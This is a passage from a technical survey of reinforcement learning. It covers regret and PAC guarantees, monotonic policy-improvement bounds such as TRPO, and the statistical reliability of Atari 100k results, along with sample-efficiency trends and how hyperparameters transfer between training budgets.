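Whether a flat curve is a failure depends on the *headroom*, the gap between current performance and the best achievable. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Its win rate will never rise again, but this is a success because the program has no headroom left.

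For the tracking agent, the headroom depends on what "achievable" means. It is 0.1 relative to a perfect agent that knows about each change in advance, but no learner can know that. An agent with enough memory to store all ten versions might recognise the current one within 20 steps and average 0.99, which would make the headroom 0.09. If no available agent can store more than one version or relearn in under 200 steps, the ceiling is 0.9 and the headroom is zero. Abel and colleagues' definition handles this ambiguity by comparing an agent only with the others in the set that the designer could have built.

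The ceiling can also move. If the task becomes harder and the best achievable score drops from 100 to 60, an agent whose score falls from 60 to 55 has still cut its headroom from 40 to 5. Behdin and colleagues list several reasons to expect the ceiling to move once an agent is in use. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter people's tastes. Hardware ages, markets shift, operators revise the goals, and the agent meets situations that its training didn't cover.

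Headroom is easy to define but hard to measure. In Pong the maximum score is known, and in checkers the result of perfect play has been proven. In most tasks, researchers can only point to another agent, or a person, with a higher score. This proves that there is headroom but doesn't show how much. If no better agent is known, that is only weak evidence that there is no headroom.

### Regret

Theorists usually measure an agent's shortfall from the ceiling as *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define it for tasks that come in episodes. Let Δₖ be the gap between the best achievable return and the expected return of the policy the agent uses in episode k. After T episodes the regret is

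R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

Average regret, which is regret divided by T, equals the best achievable return minus the average return. The average return is the normalised AUC, so if the best possible score is 100, a normalised AUC of 55 means an average regret of 45. Agents A and C from the previous section have the same AUC, so they also have the same regret. This conversion assumes that the experimenter knows the best score, gives every episode equal weight and scores the agent while it learns. Separate tests with exploration switched off will usually underestimate regret.

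A typical theorem shows that an algorithm's regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. For problems of this type, the best possible worst-case regret grows roughly as √T. If regret were 100√T, the average regret per episode would be 10 after 100 episodes, 1 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million.

Sublinear regret rules out a permanent plateau below the ceiling. Agent A, stuck at 60, adds 40 points of regret in every further episode, so its regret is linear. But sublinear regret does not guarantee stability. Imagine an agent that scores 0 in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 100 in all the others. Its total regret after T episodes is about 100√T, which is sublinear. After a million episodes it has failed 1,000 times and its average regret is 0.1, but it will keep failing forever. Dann and colleagues give the example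 of an algorithm that chooses drug treatments. Even with the best possible regret bound, it could give infinitely many patients the worst treatment available.

Many algorithms with good regret bounds keep an interval of uncertainty around the estimated value of each action and choose the action whose interval has the highest upper end. In the standard versions, when the agent stops taking an action, that action's interval slowly widens as the total number of episodes grows. Eventually its upper end is the highest again, so the agent keeps returning to every bad action, though more and more rarely.

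### Counting the bad episodes

The main alternative to regret is a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bound, which limits the number of episodes in which the algorithm falls short of the optimum by more than a tolerance ε. The designer chooses ε and a failure probability δ, and the limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit can grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/ε.

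A PAC bound rules out endless disasters, but it doesn't restrict errors within the tolerance ε. If the best possible score is 100 and ε is 5, an agent that settles at 96 satisfies the bound without ever improving again. Many PAC algorithms are designed to stop learning once they find a good enough policy, which is a small plateau by the standard of sustained improvement.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound at a small tolerance and sublinear *expected* regret on every problem. Their argument uses a slot machine with two arms. Suppose the first arm pays out slightly more often, and the algorithm stops trying the second after a finite number of pulls. On another machine, where the second arm is better, a short run of bad luck can produce the same results, so there is some chance that the algorithm stops trying the better arm. It then loses a little on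 every later pull, and its expected regret grows linearly. To avoid this, the algorithm must keep trying both arms forever, which means infinitely many mistakes on the first machine.

Dann and colleagues propose *uniform-PAC*, which requires the limit on bad episodes to hold for every tolerance at once. Suppose the limit is 1,000,000/ε². Then the agent can be more than 10 points short in at most 10,000 episodes, more than 1 point short in at most a million, and more than 0.1 points short in at most 100 million. Because the number of such episodes is finite at every tolerance, the gap must shrink to zero. They prove that an algorithm with a limit of this form converges to optimal policies with high probability, and that its regret grows at about the square-root rate. Neither the agent that fails on square numbers nor the one that settles at 96 is uniform-PAC.

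The uniform-PAC guarantee can still fail with probability up to δ. When it fails, the algorithm may settle on the wrong action and never correct the mistake, which is why uniform-PAC doesn't contradict the slot-machine result. This matters in practice because a system's designer may have to choose between a small chance of a permanent error and occasional errors that never stop.

Dann and colleagues also built a uniform-PAC algorithm, UBEV. It works like the interval methods above, except that the interval for an action depends on how often the agent has tried that action and doesn't widen while the agent isn't trying it. UBEV updates its policy after every episode, whereas many earlier algorithms update less and less often. In a small comparison on randomly generated problems, it learned significantly faster than a variant that used the older kind of interval.

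UBEV's bound is not encouraging for practice. For a test problem with 50 states, 3 actions and episodes of 10 steps, and a tolerance of 1 point out of a possible 10, the main term comes to 75 million episodes, before the constant and the logarithmic factors. The agent normally does far better than its worst case, but there is no comparable bound for a game with too many possible screens to list. The proof also assumes a fixed problem, so it doesn't cover the switching grid world.

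### Improvement at every update

Regret and PAC bounds are totals over a whole run. A *monotonic improvement* guarantee applies to each update, so the learning curve would never fall and drawdown would be zero. The most influential version comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a performance measure that is certain to improve at every step, and they cared more about what an agent achieves in a reasonable time than about its performance in the limit.

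When a method that estimates values, such as DQN, has exact estimates, switching to the action with the highest value in every state never makes the policy worse. If the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the new policy may be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return lies between 0 and 100. An error of one point in the estimates then gives a bound of 198 points, about twice the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

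Their solution starts from the *advantage* of an action, written A(s, a). This is the extra return the agent gets by taking action a once in state s and then going back to its current policy. An exact identity links the returns of an old policy and a new one:

return(new) = return(old) + expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path

To use the identity, the agent would need to know which states the new policy will visit, and it can't know that before trying the policy. So it uses the states that the old policy visits, for which it has data. This gives an estimate of the new return, the *surrogate* L. The surrogate is accurate for very small policy changes, and the problem is to determine how small they must be.

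Kakade and Langford change the policy by mixing. With probability 1 − α the agent acts as before, and with probability α it acts according to a candidate policy that looks better. Until the first time the two behave differently, they pass through the same states and the surrogate makes no error. An error needs at least two departures from the old policy, and the chance of two departures is of the order of α². In the slightly simplified form that later papers use, the bound is

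return(new) ≥ L − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the candidate policy has in any state. The expected gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α². If the candidate is better on average, a small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement.

But the steps are tiny. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose that following the candidate for one action is worth 1 extra point on average. Kakade and Langford then recommend a step size of α = 0.000025, so the agent changes its behaviour on one action in 40,000. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 points per update, or one point per 800 updates. They assume the largest advantages that the rewards could produce, so the true gain would often be larger.

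The guarantee also covers only the return from certain starting states. Kakade and Langford assume that the agent can restart in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, and the return from those states never falls. The return from the normal starting position, which most learning curves show, could still fall. The method can't be used in a history process, which never restarts.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any change of policy. In their theorem α is the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, and the 2 in the penalty becomes a 4. The square of this difference is never larger than the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so they also state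 the bound as

return(new) ≥ L − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. An algorithm can use this directly by choosing, at every update, the policy with the highest value of the right-hand side. Keeping the old policy is always an option. For the old policy the divergence is zero and L equals its true return, so the right-hand side is exactly the current return. The best choice must be at least as high, and the new policy's true return is at least as high as that. The return therefore never falls, provided the agent knows all the advantages exactly.

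The problem is that C is so large. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, it is 39,600. A policy change with a KL divergence of 0.01 is modest, like moving a choice between two actions from 50–50 to about 57–43. The penalty for this change is 396 points, even though the return can't exceed 100. To keep the penalty to 1 point, the probability of one action could rise only from 50 per cent to about 50.4 per cent.

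The table gives the same calculation for three discount factors, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest advantage of 1. The last column is the largest improvement that the theorem can guarantee in one update, even if the new policy were better in every state.

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Penalty constant C | Penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 | Largest gain the theorem can guarantee |
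|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39,600 | 396 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,996,000 | 39,960 | 0.25 |

The figures in the last column come from comparing the surrogate gain with the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change of size α can raise the surrogate by at most 200α, while the penalty is 39,600α². The difference is largest, about a quarter of a point, when α is about 0.0025. This guaranteed gain stays about the same as the discount factor γ rises, but the range of possible returns grows tenfold each time 1 − γ shrinks by a factor of ten.

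### What practical algorithms keep

Schulman and colleagues call the theoretical steps "prohibitively small". Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and instead caps the KL divergence at 0.01. It caps the average over the states visited, because a separate limit for every state would be unworkable. It also estimates the advantages from samples, and the theorem does not account for errors in those estimates. Each of these changes removes a condition that the proof needs, so TRPO keeps only the general idea of improving the surrogate without moving far from the current policy.

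TRPO works better than the arithmetic suggests. It did best on all the simulated robot tasks that Schulman and colleagues tried, including hopping and walking. A similar method with a fixed penalty instead of the cap never learned to hop or walk forwards. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tends to improve monotonically with little tuning. But their learning curves for the robots are averages over five runs, which can hide drops in performance in single runs. On Atari, they ran each version only once per game.

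Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, closed part of the gap between proof and practice. They showed that a bound also holds for the average divergence, which is what TRPO actually limits, and they worked out the furthest that the return can fall in one TRPO update:

largest fall = √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the cap on the average KL divergence, and ε is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, in absolute value. With a cap of 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and ε equal to 1, the bound permits a fall of up to 1,400 points on the 100-point scale. An ε of 1 is pessimistic for such a small policy change. If the change were spread evenly over all states and no single action had an advantage above 1 in absolute value, ε would be at most about 0.14, and the permitted fall would be 198 points. The bound is a theorem about a real algorithm's update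 rule, but both permitted falls are larger than the whole scale, so it rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues note that neural-network policies are known to collapse after bad updates and that trust-region steps usually avoid this in practice, though the evidence for the second claim is experimental.

PPO follows the theory even more loosely, because it doesn't limit how far the policy moves overall. The theory is still a common starting point. For example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), on training language-model agents, begins its analysis with the TRPO bound.

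The original proofs also assume accurate values for essentially every state and action, as if the agent kept them in a table. A neural network shares its weights across states, so correcting one estimate changes others, and smaller steps wouldn't fix this. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the guarantees behind TRPO and PPO often fail for this reason, and that training can then oscillate between policies or settle on a poor one.

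Their remedy, *Reliable Policy Iteration*, changes how the agent estimates values. It looks for the largest increase over the previous estimate, whereas most methods look for the most accurate estimate. The increase is limited by the condition that no estimate may exceed the reward for the next step plus the discounted estimate for the situation that follows. Eshwar and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates never go down and never exceed the policy's true value. The policy can still get worse, but its true value can't drop below any earlier estimate, which limits the drawdown described in the previous section. A more cautious variant mixes old and new policies, as Kakade and Langford did, and comes with a bound on the improvement at each step.

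The theorems hold for any type of function, including neural networks, but the agent must be able to apply the check to every state and action, which requires a model of the environment. For simulated robots, Eshwar and colleagues had to approximate this check. Their methods matched or beat standard ones there. The estimates often rose almost steadily and frequently stayed below the measured returns, which is encouraging but weaker than what they proved.

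Even a perfect guarantee of monotonic improvement would not ensure sustained improvement, because a curve that never falls can stay flat indefinitely. Kakade and Langford's paper gives an example with two states, i and j. The agent follows the exact gradient of its average reward in infinitely small steps, so every step is an improvement. It starts out spending 80 per cent of its time in i and 20 per cent in j. Learning to stay in i raises the reward immediately, but it also makes visits to j rarer, which slows learning about what to do in j. The share of time spent in j falls from 20 per cent to about one in ten million, and the average reward stays almost perfectly flat for a stretch of a time axis marked in tens of millions. The agent still improves during this stretch, but by amounts too small for any experiment to detect.

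## Re-analyses of published results: how many runs a claim needs and how fast sample efficiency has grown

Researchers can't yet predict from theory which of two neural-network agents will learn faster, so they have to train both and compare them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), five runs on each of the 50 or so standard Atari games, at 200 million frames per run, take more than 1,000 days of computing on a GPU (the type of chip that trains most neural networks). Most papers therefore rely on a handful of runs. To check how much such results depend on luck, Agarwal and colleagues used a benchmark with training runs short enough to repeat each experiment many times.

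### The Atari 100k benchmark

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 Atari games. This equals 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, and is one five-hundredth of the standard amount. The professional tester whose scores define human level practiced each game for about two hours, so the benchmark compares agents and a person after similar amounts of play. It leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. Because its runs are short, it takes less compute than benchmarks of similar complexity, which helps explain why it became the usual test of sample efficiency.

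Kaiser and colleagues tested whether an agent that models a game can learn it in fewer steps. Their agent, SimPLe, trains one network to predict the next frame and reward, and trains a PPO policy inside the predicted game. It then collects more data from the real game and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. Each run takes 15.2 million simulated steps, about 150 for every real one, but the benchmark counts only the real steps.

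SimPLe needed far fewer steps on almost all of the 26 games than a version of Rainbow tuned for 1 million steps. But after other researchers tuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps, each method did better on 13 games.

### Five algorithms, 100 runs each

Most of the Atari 100k results that followed came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five influential algorithms 100 times each on every game, which gave 2,600 scores per algorithm. Each score was the average return over 100 test episodes after training. Two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, are retuned versions of Rainbow. DrQ trains on slightly altered copies of the screen images, and CURL and SPR give the network an extra learning task alongside the game.

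They then simulated small studies by drawing a few of the 100 runs for each game at random (five, for example), averaging their scores, and taking the median over the 26 games. They repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of these medians shows how much a paper's headline score would vary if its researchers repeated the work with new random seeds.

The spread was large enough to reverse conclusions. Several published medians were far too high or far too low, and DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked them the other way. To see how many runs a reliable comparison needs, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Reliably detecting a 25 per cent improvement with the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10 per cent improvement took 100. Two identical copies could still differ by 20 per cent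 after 100 runs each. They estimate that a firm median on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs per game, which is more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough and more than most projects can run.

Using few runs also biases the median. Suppose an agent's true average scores in three games are 0.5, 0.6 and 5, so the true median is 0.6. The agent always gets its true score in the last two games, but in each run of the first it scores either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. With one run per game, the median is therefore 0.6 half the time and 0.9 the other half, which averages 0.75. With many runs, the first game's average settles near 0.5, so the median returns to 0.6. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a version of DrQ.

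The papers also scored their agents differently, a problem that more runs would not have fixed. CURL's protocol involved taking a maximum, much like the best-checkpoint scores discussed earlier. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far above CURL's published result. Their runs also strongly favoured DER under the usual protocol, although the published figures had put CURL ahead.

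### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Since most laboratories can't afford 50 runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues looked for summaries that get more out of a few. Suppose an agent has two runs on each of four games, with these human-normalised scores:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Pong | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
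| Alien | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The mean is 2.05, about twice human level, but only because of Boxing. The median of the four game averages is 0.75. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all the runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. In order, the eight scores are 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 6.0 and 7.0. Without the bottom two and the top two, the average is

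IQM = (0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.825

If the second Boxing run had scored 14 instead of 7, the mean would rise to 2.93 and the IQM would stay the same. If both Alien runs had scored 0, the median would stay at 0.75 but the IQM would drop from 0.825 to 0.75. The IQM is therefore less sensitive than the mean to one game with very high scores, and it uses more of the scores than the median does. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, detecting a given improvement also took far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

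Any such figure needs a range, and a *bootstrap interval* estimates one by reusing the runs that the researchers already have. For each game, a program draws two runs at random from the two in the table, possibly the same one twice. It calculates the IQM of all the runs drawn and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval, which is 0.35 to 1.25 for this agent. Even this range is probably too narrow, because Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals understated the uncertainty with three runs per game, though they were reliable with ten.

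The procedure redraws runs but not games, so the interval describes how much the result might change if the same laboratory trained the same agent again on the same games. A different choice of games could move the result outside the interval. Lu and colleagues list 24.9 points for random play in Private Eye and 69,571.3 for the human, so a modest raw score normalises to almost nothing. If Private Eye replaced Boxing in the example and the agent's normalised score there were about 0 in both runs, its IQM would be 0.225, below the bottom of the interval.

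Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting a *performance profile*, which shows the fraction of runs that score above each threshold. In the example, five of the eight runs are above 0.4 and three are above 1. If one agent's profile lies above another's everywhere, that agent is better by any sensible summary, but profiles often cross. After 200 million frames on Atari, IQN had a larger fraction of runs than Rainbow above thresholds higher than twice the human score, but a smaller fraction above lower thresholds, so the ranking depends on which thresholds matter.

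When they applied these tools to other benchmarks, many reported advances looked doubtful. On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several algorithms claimed as improvements had an estimated 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game. Two identical algorithms would each have a 50 per cent chance.

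The tools have since spread, but the number of runs has hardly grown. Lintunen and Machado report IQMs with 95 per cent bootstrap intervals from five runs per game. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, also use five runs each to compare two ways of training a simulated one-legged robot to hop. One method averages 2,853 (interval 1,837 to 3,637) and the other 2,699 (2,245 to 3,179). Because the intervals overlap, Liu and colleagues mark neither as the winner.

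### The average agent and the one that fails

A bootstrap interval around an average measures uncertainty about that average, so it narrows as researchers add runs, even though the runs vary as much as before. A company that sells robot vacuums that learn in their owners' homes needs to know how many will learn badly, and it can't work that out from a precise average.

In the final version of their guide to experiments (2024), Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval* for such cases. This is a range that contains, for example, 90 per cent of all the agents an algorithm would produce, with 95 per cent confidence. Its width settles at a fixed value as runs accumulate. When they trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, most ended with a return near −450 and some near −250. The average of −425 would be a poor prediction for an agent in the better group, and a narrow interval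 around it would not show the two groups.

Patterson and colleagues are also wary of the interquartile mean (IQM) when all the runs are on one task, because it discards the worst quarter of runs. An algorithm that failed in 5 runs out of 20 could have the same IQM as one that never failed. They saw rare but catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment they tested. On the lunar-landing task, some agents flew away and collected enormous penalties until the episode's time limit. In a cliff-walking task, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. The researchers find the IQM most useful across collections of tasks like the Atari games, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

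The standard 95 per cent confidence interval, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs and 0.7 with ten. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, the interval can also be wrong. On the small problem where one DQN run in twenty goes badly, four kinds of interval computed from ten good runs all missed the true average. An interval from a method with almost no assumptions did contain it, but that method needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell DQN from a rival, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest the bootstrap as the default.

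### How fast sample efficiency has grown

The re-analysis by Agarwal and colleagues required thousands of new training runs. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, worked from learning curves that other researchers had already published. For each algorithm, Dorner read off the time to a chosen threshold score, counted in frames. Sample efficiency is then

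sample efficiency = 1 / (number of frames needed to reach the threshold)

Dorner fixed a score and compared how many frames algorithms needed to reach it, so an algorithm that needs half the frames is twice as efficient. The score was held fixed because twice the score in a game doesn't necessarily mean twice the skill. The state of the art at each publication date is the most efficient algorithm so far, and fitting an exponential curve to those points gives a doubling time for sample efficiency.

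| Tasks | Thresholds | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, median over 57 games | The scores of DQN and three later versions | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated robots, with positions and speeds as input | Several scores on each task | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated robots, with camera images as input | Several scores on each task | 4 to 9 months |

Over five years, a doubling time of 10 months means a 64-fold gain in sample efficiency, and one of 18 months means a 10-fold gain. On Atari, the whole range comes from the choice of score threshold. Dorner estimated a doubling time of 11 months for reaching DQN's score and 18 months for reaching the score of C51, a stronger agent from 2017. The C51 estimate rests on less evidence because fewer algorithms reach a high threshold, and the record for reaching its score changed only once in three years.

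Between 2015 and 2020, the largest amount of training per Atari game rose from 200 million frames to 90 billion (47.6 years of continuous play). The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, but only every 23 months at a fixed 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation.

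A curve of score against frames doesn't show how much computation went into each frame. The *replay ratio* is the number of network updates an agent makes per environment step. DQN's is 0.25, or one update every four steps. Retuning Rainbow for Atari 100k mainly meant raising this ratio, which improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold and, in one version, used 32 times as much computation per step. On Dorner's plots this counts as progress in sample efficiency, although the algorithm dates from 2017.

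Tuning causes a similar problem. Most early researchers wanted high final scores and had little reason to make their agents learn quickly. If later researchers cared more about speed, part of the trend reflects that change in goals. Dorner couldn't retune the older algorithms to check, but notes that the fitted lines don't systematically underestimate how many frames the early algorithms used, as they would if the effect were large.

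Dorner's measure, like any time to threshold, ignores collapses in performance after the threshold is reached. It is also sensitive to the kind of luck that Agarwal and colleagues measured, because each published curve comes from a few runs, and a single lucky curve can hold the record for years. Dorner warns against extending the trends very far. On one image-based walking task, the fitted line implies that within six and a half years an agent will reach the threshold after a single step.

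### BBF

Agents have since made a much larger gain within the 100,000-step budget. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented BBF, a descendant of DQN that reached an IQM above 1.0 on Atari 100k. BBF has a much larger network than DQN and, with a replay ratio of 8, makes 32 times as many updates per step. Neither change works well alone. The performance of SR-SPR, BBF's predecessor, collapsed with a larger network.

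Several additions make the larger network usable. Agents that update very often tend to fit their early experience too closely, so after every 40,000 updates BBF resets the last layers of its network to random values and moves the image-processing layers halfway towards random values. It then relearns from its stored experience. After each reset, its learning targets count ten steps of actual rewards before relying on the network's own estimate, which speeds up learning. Over the next 10,000 updates this falls to three steps, which makes the final estimates more accurate. BBF also penalises large weights. Removing the resets, the reduction from ten steps to three or the weight penalty lowered the score.

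An agent developed on Atari 100k might do well only on its 26 games, and the benchmark doesn't use sticky actions. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore tested BBF with sticky actions on a larger set of 55 games. Sticky actions made little difference. The 29 extra games were significantly harder, but on both groups BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN after 500 times as much. DQN dates from February 2015 and BBF from May 2023, so sample efficiency grew 500-fold in 99 months. That is a doubling every 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate for reaching DQN's score. The comparison is rough because Dorner used the median over 57 games and Schwarzer and colleagues used the IQM over 55, but it suggests that the trend on Atari lasted at least until 2023.

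BBF has an IQM above 1.0 but beats the human tester on only 12 of the 26 games. Schwarzer and colleagues point instead to the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which runs fall short of a score of 1, with scores above 1 counting as no shortfall. The agent in the four-game table has a gap of 0.39, although its mean score is above 2. No agent had brought the gap to zero within about two hours of play.

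### Paying for steps with computation

BBF uses both fewer steps and fewer updates than DQN. It makes 800,000 updates over 100,000 steps, compared with DQN's 12.5 million over 50 million, although each BBF update involves a much larger network. BBF also needs less compute than some of its rivals on Atari 100k. A run takes 10 hours on half of an A100, a high-end GPU. IRIS, which learns inside a model of the game, takes a week on the same hardware. EfficientZero, which searches ahead in a learned model, scores about the same as BBF and takes 8.5 hours, but uses four GPUs and about 512 processor cores.

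Further gains at the same budget have required much more computation. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined BBF with MeanQ, an older idea that averages the estimates of several networks to reduce noise. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five networks, each with its own stored copy of the experience. Every network's learning target uses the estimates of all five, so each training step needs 25 target calculations instead of one. They compared it with ordinary BBF and with a single BBF network of about the same total size, using five runs per game and a replay ratio of 2 to save computation.

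| Agent | Replay ratio | IQM | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 2 | 0.84 | 1 |
| One BBF network, about five times larger | 2 | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2 | 0.96 | 8.1 |
| BBF, as first published | 8 | 1.045 | about 4 |

The last row comes from a different experiment, and its compute figure is an estimate that assumes compute grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the estimate is roughly right, raising BBF's replay ratio to 8 improves BBF more than the ensemble does, with about half the compute. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at higher replay ratios too, but they did not test this. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games, and they describe the improvement as modest.

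Whether eight times the computation is worthwhile depends on how hard experience is to collect. In a simulator, steps are quick to generate, so an experimenter could train ordinary BBF for longer instead. A physical robot can't speed up its two hours of practice, so adding computation may be easier. Scoring on Atari 100k assumes that steps are always the scarce resource, which is why papers that use it increasingly report computing time as well.

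### The best published score

In August 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues reported an IQM of 1.070 in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, compared with 1.045 for BBF and at most 0.673 for the ten other earlier agents in their table. Their agent also uses an ensemble. When a stored step earned a reward, the agent excludes that step's action when selecting the next action for the learning target, because they found that repeating the action can inflate its value estimates. It also resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest.

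The lead over BBF is 0.025, and Chen and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals in the table, so it could easily be luck. The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. Their agent has the higher median, 1.045 against 0.917, and beats the human tester on 14 games to BBF's 12. BBF has the higher mean, 2.247 against 1.799, because it does extremely well on a few games. The table also omits EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2, so an agent that searches ahead in a learned model may hold the record.

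## Controlled comparisons at short and long training budgets

Atari 100k and the older 200-million-frame benchmark use the same kind of games and scores, but most papers report only one of them. A few experiments have trained the same agents for both a short and a long time. The agents that learned faster often did not end up better, and sometimes the ranking reversed.

### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

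The first evidence came from the paper that introduced Atari 100k, in which Kaiser and colleagues also ran SimPLe with budgets from 20,000 to 1 million steps. SimPLe trains a PPO policy inside a learned model of the game. It did poorly with 20,000 steps, but almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000. Its scores kept improving up to 500,000 steps, but by then ordinary PPO, which learns in the real game, had caught up.

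They also continued training SimPLe's 100,000-step policy with ordinary PPO. This gave PPO a useful start but lowered its eventual performance. They attribute the lower performance to SimPLe having prepared the policy to do its best at step 100,000, by which point it had nearly stopped exploring.

SimPLe's lead at 100,000 steps also depended partly on the baseline. Because SimPLe learns mostly from simulated steps, its networks get far more updates per real step than Rainbow's normally do. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, suspected that these extra updates explained the lead, and raised Rainbow's replay ratio from 0.25 to 8. The resulting agent, OTR, is the retuned Rainbow that tied with SimPLe on games won. Its median human-normalised score was 0.204, compared with 0.102 for SimPLe and 0.023 for the version of Rainbow that Kaiser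 and colleagues had used as a baseline. More frequent updates and a few related changes therefore raised the median score of the same basic algorithm about ninefold at the same budget.

### Batch size

The *batch size* is the number of stored steps that an agent samples for each network update, and the usual value in Atari is 32. In *Small batch deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro (2023) varied it for three agents designed for Atari 100k (DER, SPR and a variant of DrQ), with six runs on each of the benchmark's 26 games. Batch size made little difference after 100,000 steps, but smaller batches were clearly better when the agents trained for 30 million frames, or 7.5 million steps.

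The same researchers trained QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN, for the full 200 million frames on 20 games. Agents with large batches tended to plateau, while those with small batches seemed to keep improving. Reducing the batch from 32 to 8 raised QR-DQN's performance by about 50 per cent and cut its running time by 29 per cent. No learning rate they tried made the batch of 32 perform as well as the smaller ones, so a poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the gap.

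Smaller batches didn't help plain DQN, apparently because its learning targets count only one step of actual reward. When the targets counted three steps, smaller batches helped DQN too.

### Which settings carry over

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024), a larger study by some of the same researchers, examined how often this happens with other hyperparameters. It tested 12 hyperparameters on DER and the DrQ variant, with five runs per game on the 26 games. The researchers trained agents for 100,000 steps and for 10 million steps (40 million frames), and the study took about 108,000 runs.

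They summarise the results in a *tuning hyperparameter consistency* (THC) score. Suppose a hyperparameter has m possible values. The researchers rank the values by final performance at each budget, and values whose uncertainty ranges overlap share an averaged rank. For each value they take the gap between its highest and lowest rank, divide it by m − 1, and average over all the values:

THC = (1/m) Σ (highest rank − lowest rank) / (m − 1)

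A THC score of 0 means that the order is the same at both budgets, so a setting chosen at one should work at the other. If three values rank 1, 2, 3 at the short budget and 3, 2, 1 at the long one, their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2, and the score is 0.67. If all three tie at the short budget, each has rank 2, and if they then separate into 1, 2, 3 at the long budget, the score is 0.33. A middling score can therefore mean that differences appear only with longer training, as they did for batch size.

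Most of the best settings did not carry over between the two budgets. The table lists the clearest failures.

| Setting | At 100,000 steps | At 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser | Best below 0.00015 | Best at 0.015 |
| Frequency of network updates | One update per step is best | Less frequent updates are much better |
| Steps of actual reward in the learning target | About 10 is best | Fewer are better, as low as 1 for DER |
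| Image-processing layers at a quarter of the usual width | Worst width | Best width |
| Layer normalisation in the fully connected layers | Worse than no normalisation | Best option |

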